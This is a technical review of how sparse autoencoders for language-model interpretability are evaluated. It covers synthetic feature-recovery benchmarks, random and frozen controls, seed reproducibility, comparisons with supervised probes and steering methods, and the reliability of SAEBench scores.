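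In the first experiment, where all features fired equally often, TopK recovered 99.9 per cent of them. BatchTopK recovered 3 of the 3,200, and JumpReLU and Matryoshka recovered almost none, although all three explained about 67 per cent of the variance. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that TopK's hard limit on active latents leaves less room for alternative solutions, but the experiment does not isolate this cause.

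In the second experiment, the firing rates had a long tail, as they do in real SAEs. The most common features fired in about 6 per cent of samples and the rarest in about 3 per million. All four types explained about 71 per cent of the variance. TopK recovered 43 per cent of the features and the others 7 to 9 per cent, almost all of them among the most frequent. At these rates, the most frequent tenth of the features accounts for about 63 per cent of all firings, so an SAE can explain much of the variance while missing nearly all the other features.

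An explained variance of 71 per cent is fairly low here, because the data contain no noise and the true features with their true coefficients would explain 100 per cent. A researcher working on a real model does not know the highest achievable value, so they would not have this reason to be suspicious of the result.

### SynthSAEBench

*SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026) uses a larger simulator with more structure. The simulator has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions, and about 34 fire at a time. Two thirds of the features belong to trees, in which a specific feature such as "golden retriever" can fire only if its parent "dog" does. Features with the same parent cannot fire together. Random correlations also make some features more likely to fire together.

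The SAEs in the standard test have only 4,096 latents, because Chanin and Garriga-Alonso expect real SAEs to have fewer latents than a language model has features. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) assumes that such an SAE should learn roughly the 4,096 most frequent features. An artificial "oracle" with exactly these features gets perfect MCC and F1 scores, although it lacks three quarters of the full list of features.

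Chanin and Garriga-Alonso trained five types of SAE, with L0 between 15 and 45. Matryoshka SAEs had the best MCC and F1 despite their poor reconstruction. Their F1 peaked at about 0.88, while probes trained with labels on the same activations averaged 0.97 on the 4,096 most frequent features. The activations therefore contained enough information to detect these features almost perfectly, but the SAEs did not capture all of it. Raising L0 improved recall but lowered precision, so no setting made the latents reliable detectors.

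Matching pursuit had the best reconstruction but poor MCC and F1. To find out why, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso kept the number of features fixed and reduced the number of dimensions from 1,536 to 256, which makes the feature directions overlap more. Explained variance fell for the other types but rose for matching pursuit, even as its MCC and F1 fell. They conclude that matching pursuit exploits accidental overlaps between features to fit the activations. One likely reason is that 25 directions, each picked to fit what the previous ones left unexplained, can cover much more of a 256-dimensional space than of a 1,536-dimensional one.

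### Why the verdicts differ

The recovery figures from the two studies are not directly comparable. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, warn that they come from different generators, architectures and matching rules. The main differences are as follows:

| | Korznikov and colleagues' simulator | SynthSAEBench |
|---|---|---|
| Features and dimensions | 3,200 in 100 | 16,384 in 768 |
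| Average similarity of a feature to its closest neighbour | about 0.36 | about 0.15 |
| Latents | 3,200 | 4,096 |
| Firing rates | equal, or from 0.0003% to 6% | from 0.05% to 40% |
| Relations between features | none | hierarchy and correlation |
| Types of SAE in both tests | BatchTopK, JumpReLU, Matryoshka | the same three |
| Types in only one test | TopK | standard (L1), matching pursuit |
| Recovery score | share of features above 0.8 | MCC and F1 |

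Differences in dictionary size, hierarchy and correlation cannot explain why the three shared SAE types did so much worse in the first simulator. Having too few latents encourages an SAE to merge features, but the SAEs in that simulator had one latent for every feature. Hierarchy and correlation should make recovery harder, but only SynthSAEBench has them. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso strengthened the correlations, explained variance mostly rose and F1 fell slightly. These changes were small compared with the effect of overlap.

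Overlap is a better candidate. Vafaii, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow*, repeated the test with different numbers of dimensions on a slightly modified SynthSAEBench. Their results for MCC, averaged over three runs, include:

| Type of SAE | 768 dimensions | 256 dimensions |
|---|---|---|
| Matryoshka | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| JumpReLU | 0.74 | 0.56 |
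| BatchTopK | 0.73 | 0.49 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.71 | 0.68 |
| Standard (L1) | 0.60 | 0.58 |

The three types that failed in the 3,200-feature test also lost the most when overlap increased. At 256 dimensions, a feature's average similarity to its closest neighbour is about 0.25, still well below the 0.36 in that test. Matching pursuit ranks fourth by MCC at 768 dimensions but first at 256, so it is not always weak at recovering directions.

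Firing rates also affect recovery. About half the features in the long-tailed experiment were rarer than the rarest feature in SynthSAEBench. They also counted fully in the recovery percentage, whereas a 4,096-latent SAE can get a perfect MCC without learning any rare features. Vafaii and colleagues show that SAEs learn rare features slowly because a feature changes its latent's direction only when it fires, which makes the average update proportional to the firing rate. In their analysis, if the highest firing rate is 800 times the lowest, as in SynthSAEBench, the slowest part of the dictionary takes at least 800 times as long to learn as the fastest. The ratio of firing rates is about 20,000 in the long-tailed experiment. Adam, the optimiser used to train many SAEs, reduces the gap in learning time but doesn't close it. Rare features can't be the whole explanation, though, because three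 of the four types also failed when all features fired equally often.

Without TopK, the equal-rate experiment would have looked like evidence that SAEs cannot recover features in such a crowded space at all. Vafaii and colleagues offer a possible reason for TopK's success. Overlapping features compete to explain an activation, just as rain and a sprinkler compete to explain wet grass. In their numerical example, each has a probability of 29 per cent when the state of the roof is uninformative. If the roof is clearly wet, the probability of rain rises to 96 per cent and that of the sprinkler falls to 3 per cent, although the grass is no wetter than before.

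They prove that an encoder cannot in general compute these probabilities exactly if each latent depends on a single weighted sum of the input. The proof covers JumpReLU, as well as BatchTopK and Matryoshka when they use a fixed threshold after training, but not TopK, in which latents compete for a limited number of places. Vafaii and colleagues tested competition in a method of their own, whose latents repeatedly suppress others that overlap with them, but they did not test TopK. At 256 dimensions, adding suppression raised the MCC from 0.28 to 0.69. With settings chosen separately for each number of dimensions, the method kept an MCC of about 0.8 from 1,536 dimensions down to 384. The current version takes 12 to 14 times as long to train as BatchTopK.

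Korznikov and colleagues also ran their four types of SAE on SynthSAEBench, using the settings from their own experiment. With 20 active latents, the average similarity between a feature and its nearest match was 0.64 for TopK, 0.44 for JumpReLU, 0.32 for BatchTopK and 0.31 for Matryoshka. TopK also scored highest and Matryoshka lowest with 100 active latents. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had previously found Matryoshka to be the best of five types on the same simulator.

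The simulator cannot explain this reversal, but the scores and the training recipes both differ. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso tuned JumpReLU for synthetic data and gave Matryoshka a modified training loss that leaves fewer latents permanently inactive. Neither group tried the other's recipes, so it is unclear how much of the disagreement comes from the types of SAE and how much from how well each group trained them.

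### What failing and passing imply

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso describe their benchmark as a lower-bound test. SAEs assume that features are straight directions that add up, and the simulator makes this true by construction. A method that fails here is unlikely to work on a real language model, where the assumption may be false. SAEs make mistakes even in the simulator, which counters the common defence that they do badly on language models only because real features are not straight directions.

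Korznikov and colleagues argue that their 3,200-feature simulator is an easy test because its features are independent. The features are independent, but the argument works only if the simulator is no harder than a real model in other ways, and its features overlap unusually heavily. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso estimate that SynthSAEBench has about as much overlap as a billion random features would have in a language model with roughly 2,000 dimensions. The 3,200-feature simulator has more than twice that. The failure of three types of SAE on it is therefore weaker evidence about real models than it first appears. However, real features may overlap more than random directions do, and nobody knows the right values for a simulator's settings.

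There is some evidence that SynthSAEBench resembles real activations in relevant ways. On both SynthSAEBench and language models, Matryoshka SAEs score well on tests of latent quality despite poor reconstruction, matching pursuit reconstructs well but scores poorly on those tests, and supervised probes beat SAEs. The trajectory benchmark similarly found that similar methods did well on simulated and real cells. However, the tests of latent quality on language models are proxy metrics, and Chanin's later audit found some of them unreliable.

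Passing a simulator test is weaker evidence about a method than failing one. A perfect score on either simulator would show that the method finds straight directions when all the features are straight directions. If a language model represents the days of the week on a circle, that score is little evidence that the method would find the circle. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) therefore builds its artificial activations from circles, spheres and other shapes.

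TopK's near-perfect result in the equal-rate experiment also did not carry over to a real model. Korznikov and colleagues trained TopK on activations from the language model Gemma-2-2B and found that versions with partly random, frozen weights were competitive with the fully trained one, as with other types of SAE. They concluded that TopK's advantage on artificial data came from the simplified setup.

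## Comparing trained dictionaries with random and supervised controls

The true features of a real language model are unknown, but researchers can still compare an SAE's scores with a floor set by a random control and a ceiling set by a method trained with labels.

Suppose a latent from a trained dictionary predicts the topic of news articles with 72 per cent accuracy, where guessing would give 50 per cent. If a latent from a random dictionary reaches 69 per cent, training the dictionary added only 3 of the 22 points above chance. If a probe trained with labels reaches 95 per cent, the activations contain a good deal of information about the topic that the trained dictionary's latent misses.

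### Scoring a description of a latent

The usual interpretability score measures how well a description predicts when a latent activates. Korznikov and colleagues sampled 200 latents from each SAE and showed a language model up to 15 of the passages that activated each latent most strongly. The model wrote a short description of each latent, such as "math expressions". A second copy of the model then read 100 passages, half of which activated the latent, and used the description to predict which ones did. The score is the share of correct predictions, so guessing gives 0.5.

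A variant called fuzzing marks individual words in each passage. The judge has to decide from the description whether the marked words are the ones that activate the latent.

Both versions give high scores to any pattern that is easy to describe. A latent that fires only on the word "lion" would score nearly perfectly, even if the model doesn't use that feature.

### SAEs trained on random transformers

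In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap and colleagues tested whether these scores depend on the language model having learned anything. They trained SAEs on the Pythia models, which are transformers with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on the same models before any training. They also trained SAEs on randomised copies. In some copies, they replaced every weight with random numbers that had the same mean and variance as the trained weights. In others, they kept the trained embeddings, the vectors that represent words at the model's input, and randomised the rest.

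Another control, which was meant to fail, used the trained model but gave every word a new random vector each time it appeared, so the model had no consistent input.

For the largest model, the fuzzing scores of the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control with inconsistent input scored close to chance. The scores separated trained from random models better when the models were small.

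One possible reason is that a random network preserves much of the structure of its input. If an activation is a sparse combination of directions, x = Dz, then multiplying it by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z.

The directions have changed, but the sparse coefficients z are the same, so an SAE can still find latents that activate on particular words. Heap and colleagues also found signs in small experiments that random networks can make activations sparser than their input, but they did not determine which effect matters more.

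Heap and colleagues did find a measure that distinguished the trained models, the entropy of the words on which a latent fires. A latent that fires only on "lion" has an entropy of 0 bits, and one that fires equally on eight different words has 3 bits. In trained models, the entropy rose in later layers, as expected if later features are more abstract. In randomised models, it was mostly lower and did not rise in this way. But the control with inconsistent input also had high entropy, so high entropy alone is not a good sign. Heap and colleagues claim that a high average interpretability score is not enough to show that SAEs learn something extra from trained models, but they do not claim that SAEs learn nothing extra.

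### Three ways of freezing a dictionary

Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and limited what the SAE could learn from it. They used activations from two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, and compared fully trained SAEs with three controls:

- In the frozen decoder, the latents' directions stay random, and only the encoder learns when each latent should fire.
- In the frozen encoder, random projections of the activation determine when latents fire, and only the directions are free to change.
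- In the soft-frozen decoder, the directions can move, but each must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

Besides interpretability, they measured performance on sparse probing and causal editing. For sparse probing, they found the latent that differed most between examples with and without a concept, then trained a classifier on that latent alone. For causal editing, they replaced some of the latent values for a word such as "Paris" with those for "Tokyo". A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still say that its people speak French. The editing score averages how well the edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves the others unchanged.

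The paper's summary reports that the controls match trained SAEs, with 0.87 against 0.90 for interpretability, 0.69 against 0.72 for probing and 0.73 against 0.72 for editing. These figures take the best control for each measure. The soft-frozen decoder produced the scores for interpretability and editing, and the frozen decoder produced the one for probing. No single control came equally close on all three, as the results for one type of SAE (BatchTopK) on layer 12 of Gemma show:

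| | Explained variance | Probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The frozen decoder in this table also benefited from some information about the data. Korznikov and colleagues drew its random directions from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations, so those directions pointed more often where activations vary most.

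### How much the controls could still learn

A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees, which leaves considerable room for learning. Suppose a latent starts in a random direction r that is perpendicular to a feature f. It can move to

0.8r + 0.6f,

which has a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of only about 1/√2304, or 0.02.

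Korznikov and colleagues' results with tighter limits support their view better than their calculation that almost certainly none of the 73,728 latents could point exactly along a given feature. The calculation is correct, but a latent can respond to a feature, or push the model towards it, without pointing exactly along it. At a minimum similarity of 0.95, a latent can reach a similarity of only 0.31 with a perpendicular feature, yet the editing score fell only to 0.68 and the probing score to 0.64. The editing score fell much further, to 0.55, when the directions could not move at all.

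The limit also applies only to the decoder, so in both the frozen and soft-frozen decoder controls, the encoder could still learn when each latent should fire. The interpretability and probing scores depend only on firing, so the frozen encoder is the stricter control for these two measures. It did worse, with only about 30 per cent of its latents scoring above 0.7 for interpretability, while the fully trained SAE averaged 0.90.

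The fully trained SAEs also beat the controls in most statistical tests. Korznikov and colleagues trained each version with three random seeds and made 30 comparisons between the fully trained SAEs and the controls on each measure. The trained SAEs were significantly better in 21 comparisons for probing, 20 for editing and all 30 for explained variance. Because each version had only three runs, the remaining comparisons are weak evidence that the controls are equally good.

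The editing results from the other two layers are weak evidence either way. Trained SAEs scored 0.51 to 0.53 there, and the controls scored 0.48 to 0.52. An edit that changes nothing should score about 0.5, because it gets 0 for the intended change and 1 for leaving other facts alone. One control on Llama scored 0.485 for editing even though its explained variance was zero and its probing results were at chance. The scores on these layers are probably so close because hardly any edits succeeded, even with trained SAEs.

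### Poor dictionaries or poor scores

When a trained SAE and a random control get the same score, it could mean either that training added nothing useful or that the score cannot detect what it added. Korznikov and colleagues call their findings a critique of current evaluation methods, "not a verdict against SAEs as a paradigm". Their evidence against the dictionaries themselves comes mainly from artificial activations, where three of four types of SAE missed most of the known features.

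Evidence from vision models also suggests that the usual scores miss real differences between trained and untrained SAEs. Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared latents with attributes that people had labelled in images, such as a bird's striped belly. They let several latents jointly match one attribute, since an SAE may split a concept between them. They also made pairs of images that differed in a single attribute and checked whether the matching latents switched on or off accordingly. Of the measures they evaluated, only these two reliably separated trained SAEs from untrained ones.

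An entirely untrained SAE is an easier control to beat than a soft-frozen one, so this result does not contradict the findings on Gemma and Llama. It shows that trained dictionaries can contain something that common scores miss. Klotz and colleagues also subtract the untrained SAE's matching score from the trained one's, because a larger dictionary is more likely to produce a match by accident. They found that larger dictionaries matched the labels better but tended to respond less accurately when an attribute changed.

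Korznikov and colleagues recommend that anyone proposing a new type of SAE train all three frozen controls on the same data and report the gap for each measure separately. A large gap would be evidence that the SAE had learned something the controls could not, but it would not be evidence that the SAE's latents are the model's own features.

### Retraining with another random seed

If an SAE finds the one correct list of features, retraining it from different random weights should give the same list. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, tested this by training two SAEs with about 32,000 latents each on a layer of Pythia-160M, using the same data in the same order. They then paired the latents one to one, much as in the MCC, once by encoder direction and once by decoder direction. They counted a latent as shared if it had the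 same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7.

Only 42 per cent of the latents were shared between runs. For SAEs with 131,000 latents on Llama 3 8B, the figure was 30 per cent. Adding more runs increased the share of latents with a match, but slowly. With nine SAEs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of the latents in a given SAE still had no match in any of the other eight.

Many of the unmatched latents were easy to interpret. One fired on abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.87. Shared latents had higher scores on average, but a high score did not mean that the latent would appear in another run.

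Partial overlap does not prove that the unmatched latents are wrong. If a model had 100,000 features and each SAE perfectly learned a random 50,000 of them, two SAEs would share about half their latents. In that case, larger dictionaries would overlap more because each would cover more of the features, but Paulo and Belrose found that they overlapped less. They conclude that an SAE gives one useful way to divide up the activations, rather than a complete list of the features the model uses. They also mention that the overlap could be partial because some features are curved and different runs approximate them with different straight directions.

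Overlap also increased with longer training and was higher for SAEs with an L1 penalty than for TopK SAEs. Earlier studies of smaller L1 SAEs on GPT-2 found that over 90 per cent of latents were shared. Yet the L1 type had the lowest recovery score of five types in one of the tests on artificial activations, so the more stable method is not necessarily the more accurate one. *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) also separates the two questions, with the subtitle "Functional Behavior does not Guarantee Feature Reproducibility".

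Comparisons between SAEs can also overstate their similarity if the SAEs share a starting point. Paulo and Belrose learned that Google DeepMind had used the same seed for every SAE in Gemma Scope, a widely used public collection. They suspect this is why other researchers had found closely matching latents in adjacent layers. Some trajectory inference programs appeared stable for a similar reason.

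### What supervised probes achieve

An SAE could beat every random control and still be less useful than a simple method with labels. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) compared classifiers built on SAE latents with ordinary classifiers in four difficult situations: few labelled examples, one class much rarer than the other, errors in the labels, and test data that differ from the training data. The SAE classifiers did not consistently beat the ordinary ones, although latents that correspond to meaningful concepts should help most in these situations, where the labels alone are a poor guide.

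SAEs at first seemed better at some other tasks, such as detecting that a classifier relies on a misleading correlation. *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the project, reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers had tried hard to find a strong baseline. An advantage over a weak baseline may therefore reflect only a lack of effort in finding a stronger one.

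Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar result in March 2025. They tried to detect harmful intent in user prompts drawn from a different distribution than the training prompts. SAEs did worse than linear probes, which the team found very effective and which took little compute. Partly because of this result, the team made fundamental SAE research a lower priority for the time being.

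### AxBench

*AxBench* (Wu, Arora et al., 2025) compared how well different methods detect a concept in a text and steer a model to write about it. The concepts, 500 for each of four layers of Gemma models, came from published descriptions of SAE latents, which might be expected to favour SAEs. The supervised methods received 144 training examples per concept, half of them containing it. The simplest of these methods, difference in means, subtracts the average activation without the concept from the average with it. The resulting direction can detect the concept, and adding it to the model's activations can steer the model.

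The detection score is again the chance of ranking a random positive example above a random negative one. For steering, a language model rated each response from 0 to 2 for including the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so a response that fails completely on one of them gets 0. The averages over the four layers include:

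| Method | Detection (0 to 1) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.93 | 0.89 |
| Fine-tuning (LoRA) | not tested | 0.62 |
| Difference in means | 0.94 | 0.24 |
| Linear probe | 0.94 | 0.10 |
| SAE latent with the matching description | 0.70 | 0.17 |
| SAE latent chosen with labels | 0.92 | 0.16 |
| Word counts | 0.91 | not applicable |

Using labels to choose the latent raised the detection score from 0.70 to 0.92. The dictionary therefore often contained a good detector for the concept, but under a different description. Wu and colleagues acknowledge that poor automatic descriptions partly explain the SAEs' low scores.

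The word-count classifier does not use the model's activations, yet it detects concepts almost as well as the best latent. A high detection score on these texts is therefore weak evidence that a method has found a variable inside the model.

The supervised ceiling also depends on the task. The linear probe was among the best methods for detection but steered worse than SAEs did. Prompting steered best, which matters for controlling a model. But it works because developers train models to follow instructions, and its success does not show which variables the activations encode.

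### Better ways of choosing latents

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue in *Steering LLMs?* that AxBench underestimated SAEs. They matched latents with the tags users gave to posts on Stack Exchange's question-and-answer forums, and kept the 50 best matches that also passed a test of their effect on the model's output. On several forums, the latents steered Gemma-2-9B about as well as LoRA had in AxBench, but not as well as prompting.

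The comparison with LoRA is indirect because Jørgensen and Hansen took LoRA's score from AxBench instead of running LoRA on their own concepts. Those concepts may also have been easier, since prompting scored higher with the new tags than with the old descriptions. More importantly for label-free discovery, they needed labels to choose the latents. Their result is evidence that the dictionary contains directions that steer well, but not that someone without labels could identify them.

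They also found that dropping the test of a latent's effect on the output made little difference. Latents chosen only for firing on posts about a topic usually also made the model write about it. This is better evidence than a matching description alone, because it connects what activates a latent with its effect on the output.

Latents can be chosen by their effects, without labels. Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, amplified one latent at a time and measured how much this changed the model's confidence in its next word. Choosing latents that caused large changes improved steering scores by 53 per cent on average over the best previous selection method. A latent with a large effect may still have the wrong description.

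Before this selection, Wang and colleagues had compared 90 SAEs and found only a weak relationship between interpretability and steering, with a rank correlation (Kendall's tau) of about 0.30. This means that the more interpretable of two randomly chosen SAEs was also better at steering about 65 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The relationship disappeared among the latents with the largest effects.

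### The case for dictionaries as a discovery tool

All these supervised comparisons start from a concept that somebody has already named, so they do not test how well SAEs work for exploration, the main use Barez and colleagues recommend for label-free methods. Peng, Movva and colleagues defend SAEs on this ground in a 2025 paper titled *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, which *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026) cites. Wu and colleagues also note that their supervised methods require concepts to be known beforehand, and Kantamneni and colleagues say they cannot rule out that SAEs are useful for other tasks.

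The defence is a good reply to the claim that probes make SAEs unnecessary. A researcher could use a dictionary to notice an unexpected pattern, collect new labelled examples of it, and train a probe to detect it reliably. The dictionary would have been useful even if the probe were the better detector.

But the random controls still show that an appealing description is not enough to establish that a dictionary has discovered a feature, since Korznikov and colleagues found soft-frozen and frozen-encoder latents with descriptions such as "words expressing kindness and positive traits of individuals". The seed experiments show that failing to find a variable in one dictionary is poor evidence that the model lacks it, because so many latents appear in only one run. To measure discovery directly, researchers would need a model with a variable known to them but not to the people searching for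 it, and would need to compare how often the searchers find it with and without a dictionary.

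## Testing the scores used to rank sparse dictionaries

Researchers who design new types of SAE usually compare them by proxy metrics. If a metric is unreliable, they may adopt changes that do not help and discard useful ones. In *SAEBench*, Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) collected eight metrics in one software package and applied them to more than 200 SAEs. In October 2026, *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* still described SAEBench as the standard benchmark for SAEs. Chanin, who co-wrote *SAEBench*, tested six of its scores in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* and concluded that researchers should stop using two of them.

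### What the six scores measure

In their comparison with random controls, Korznikov and colleagues used versions of three of the six scores: automated interpretability, sparse probing and RAVEL, the editing test about Paris and Japan. Sparse probing in SAEBench can use several latents instead of one. A variant called sae-probes uses 113 datasets instead of 5 and chooses the classifier's settings by cross-validation, which means testing several settings on held-out parts of the training data.

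The other two scores measure what happens to a classifier when researchers remove latents by setting them to zero. Spurious correlation removal (SCR) starts with a classifier trained on biographies in which, for example, every professor is a man and every nurse is a woman, so it learns gender along with profession. The researchers remove the latents most associated with gender, then test the classifier on biographies with all four combinations. The score is

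SCR = (accuracy after removal − accuracy before) / (accuracy of an unbiased classifier − accuracy before).

If removing the latents raises accuracy from 0.60 to 0.70, and a classifier trained only on profession reaches 0.95, SCR is 0.10/0.35, or 0.29.

Targeted probe perturbation (TPP) uses one classifier for each of several classes, such as dentists and architects. The researchers remove the latents that matter most for one class. TPP is the resulting drop in that classifier's accuracy minus the average drop for the other classifiers. If removing the "dentist" latents lowers the dentist classifier's accuracy by 0.20 and the others' by 0.02 on average, TPP is 0.18. Both SCR and TPP depend on how many latents the researchers remove. Karvonen and colleagues mainly reported results for 20, while Chanin treats 10 as the standard setting.

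### Five properties of a good score

Chanin argues that a good score should:

- be higher for SAEs that are known to be better
- rise as training proceeds
- stay the same when someone recomputes it with a different random seed
- separate SAEs by much more than it fluctuates between checkpoints, the saved copies of an SAE during training
- rank SAEs in the same order under different but equally reasonable settings

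No single set of SAEs can fully test the scores, so Chanin scored the same SAE repeatedly, followed the scores through training, and compared them with known feature recovery on artificial activations. Saelens and colleagues had similarly tested their trajectory metrics before ranking any methods.

### Scoring the same dictionary five times

For the first test, Chanin scored one SAE from Gemma Scope, with about 65,000 latents, using five random seeds. The seed determines, for example, which latents the interpretability score samples. Because the SAE was the same each time, any variation was noise, which the table gives as a percentage of the mean:

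| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Noise | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, 1 latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| RAVEL, overall | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.174 | 0.008 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | 0.351 | 0.022 | 6.2% | 0.086 |
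| TPP, 50 latents removed | 0.094 | 0.021 | 23% | 0.083 |

In the full results, TPP's noise reached 39 per cent with ten latents removed. The percentages make TPP look worse than it is because its mean is close to zero when few latents are removed. With 50 removed, its standard deviation is about the same as SCR's with 500 removed.

The last column shows how far apart two SAEs' scores must be, with one evaluation each, before noise becomes an unlikely explanation. If a score has standard deviation s, the difference between two scores has standard deviation √2·s, because both are noisy. If s were known exactly, noise alone would produce a difference of more than 1.96 × √2·s, or 2.77s, in 5 per cent of comparisons. Chanin had estimated s from only five runs, so the calculation uses the t-distribution, which allows for this uncertainty and replaces 1.96 with 2.78:

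smallest reliable difference = 2.78 × √2 × s ≈ 3.93s.

For SCR with ten latents removed, the threshold is 3.93 × 0.008, or 0.031. If one SAE scores 0.17 and another 0.19, a single evaluation of each is not enough to conclude that the second is better, but it would be if the second scored 0.21. For TPP with ten latents removed, the threshold is 0.039, which is larger than the mean score of 0.025.

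Averaging several evaluations of each SAE lowers the threshold. By Chanin's formula, it falls to about 2.27s with three evaluations and 1.46s with five. The paper prints 1.6s and 1.0s, which do not follow from the formula. With three evaluations of each SAE, the difference between 0.17 and 0.19 would be just large enough to be reliable.

These thresholds cover only evaluation noise. To show that one type of SAE is better than another, researchers also have to allow for variation between training runs. When Vafaii and colleagues trained the same type of SAE with five seeds, its overall RAVEL score had a standard deviation of 0.009, nine times what Chanin found by rescoring one SAE. By the same formula, the RAVEL threshold for comparing two single training runs would be about 0.035, not 0.004.

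### Scores that fall during training

For the second test, Chanin trained four SAEs on Gemma-2-2B, two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka, and scored them at checkpoints throughout training. Sparse probing, sae-probes, automated interpretability and overall RAVEL scores rose for all four. With 500 latents removed, SCR and TPP fell for all four. With ten removed, SCR still fell for both BatchTopK SAEs, but TPP rose for all four SAEs.

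A falling score would be correct if training made the SAEs worse at separating concepts. Karvonen and colleagues had suggested a similar explanation for why SCR was usually lower for larger dictionaries, which may split a concept among more latents. But splitting should lower TPP most when researchers remove only a few latents, since those few would cover less of the concept, and Chanin found the opposite.

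Chanin also divided the spread between the four SAEs' average scores by each score's fluctuation around its trend. The ratio was 14 for reconstruction error, 5 to 7 for sae-probes, 3 to 4 for ordinary sparse probing, 2.6 for overall RAVEL and 1.8 for automated interpretability. Reconstruction error separates SAEs most clearly, but an SAE can reconstruct activations perfectly with the wrong directions, as the example of two merged features showed.

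### Telling close variants apart

These four SAEs were deliberately very different, but researchers often compare SAEs that differ in a single setting. Chanin therefore trained four variants of a Matryoshka SAE, using three seeds for each. The variants differed only in how many nested dictionary sizes each training step used. Chanin then calculated 34 scores, counting different settings of the same score separately, and measured how much of the variation in each came from differences between variants, seeds and checkpoints.

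In simulations of pure noise, the variants accounted for more than 20 per cent of the variation in fewer than one in 1,000 trials. They accounted for more than 20 per cent in only seven of the 34 real scores. Four of these were basic measures, three of reconstruction and one of how many latents ever fire. The other three were sae-probes with one latent, sae-probes with five latents, and overall RAVEL.

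RAVEL's place among the seven is doubtful. The simulation treated checkpoints as independent, but checkpoints from the same training run resemble each other, so a score that varies a lot between seeds can pass too easily. Seeds accounted for 26 per cent of the variation in RAVEL and variants for 25 per cent, and the rankings from different seeds had an average correlation of 0.20. For the two versions of sae-probes, seeds accounted for 8 or 9 per cent and the rankings correlated at 0.67.

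On nine scores, including SCR and TPP with ten latents removed, each of the three seeds produced a different best variant. Chanin acknowledges that this is weaker evidence against the scores than it seems, because picking winners at random would give three different ones 38 per cent of the time, or on about 13 of the 34 scores. The average rank correlation between scores was also only 0.08 for the close variants, compared with 0.44 for the four very different SAEs.

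### Comparing the scores with known recovery

A score can be repeatable and separate SAEs clearly but still measure the wrong thing. For example, counting the latents in a dictionary gives the same result every time and perfectly separates large dictionaries from small ones, but the count is not evidence that the latents match the model's features.

The third test therefore used SynthSAEBench, the simulator with 16,384 known features that Chanin and Garriga-Alonso had built. Chanin trained 35 SAEs on it, covering five types at seven levels of sparsity, and created artificial versions of the benchmark's tasks. A probing task might be to tell whether feature 1,347 is active. For TPP, the classes were groups of four features with the same parent. Chanin then computed the rank correlation between each score and the SAEs' true recovery, measured by MCC and F1, and counted a score as successful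 if it tracked either one. The correlations with MCC include:

| Score | Features the SAEs should track | Features they should not track |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, 1 latent | 0.70 | 0.01 |
| Sparse probing, 4 latents | 0.76 | 0.23 |
| Sparse probing, 16 latents | 0.49 | 0.19 |
| TPP, 10 latents removed | −0.03 | 0.42 |
| TPP, 100 latents removed | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| TPP, 500 latents removed | 0.60 | 0.71 |
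| SCR, 10 latents removed | 0.65 | not tested |
| SCR, 100 latents removed | −0.15 | not tested |
| SCR, 500 latents removed | −0.64 | not tested |

Sparse probing scores tracked MCC fairly well, but they could not distinguish between good SAEs when the tasks were easy. Probes that used 16 latents to detect single features were more than 99 per cent accurate for almost every SAE, although MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

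With ten latents removed, SCR appears to do about as well as sparse probing. But it ranked the oracle, the artificial dictionary with perfect MCC and F1, below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs, possibly because a perfect dictionary needs only one latent per feature, so removing ten also removes several that the classifier should keep. With 500 latents removed, better SAEs generally got lower scores.

TPP failed either the second or the third test at every setting in the table. With ten latents removed, it rose during training but did not correlate with MCC. With 100 or 500 removed, it correlated with MCC but fell during training.

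### Tasks about features the dictionary does not track

The last column of the table is a negative control. Some tasks concerned features outside the 4,096 most common ones, such as feature 12,492. Even the oracle has no latent for that feature, so a better dictionary should not score higher on that task.

Sparse probing had little correlation with MCC on these tasks, as it should, although its correlation with F1 was between −0.35 and −0.58. TPP correlated more strongly with MCC on the untracked features than on the tracked ones, which suggests that it reflects something other than cleanly separated features. SCR had no such control because it requires examples in which two features are active together, which almost never happens with the rare features.

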